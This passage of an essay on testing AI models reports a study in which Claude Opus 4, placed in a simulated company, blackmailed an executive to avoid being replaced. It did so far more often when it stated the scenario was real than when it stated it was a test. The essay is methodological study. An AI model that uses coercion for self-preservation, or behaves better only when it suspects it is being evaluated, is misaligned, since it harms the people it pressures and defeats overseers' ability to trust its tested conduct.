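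A model may behave differently when it thinks a situation is real. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models in a simulated company where a model could prevent its own replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so something else about those runs might explain part of the gap. Still, a gap that large makes it risky to infer a model's commitments from dilemmas it can recognise as tests, just as the bookkeeper's refusal would mean little if she thought the offer was a joke.

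Language models are easier to retest than people. A model receives both tests and real requests as text, so a researcher can copy a real conflict from the records, change the names and see whether the model chooses the same way again. The bookkeeper would remember the first offer if someone made it to her again.
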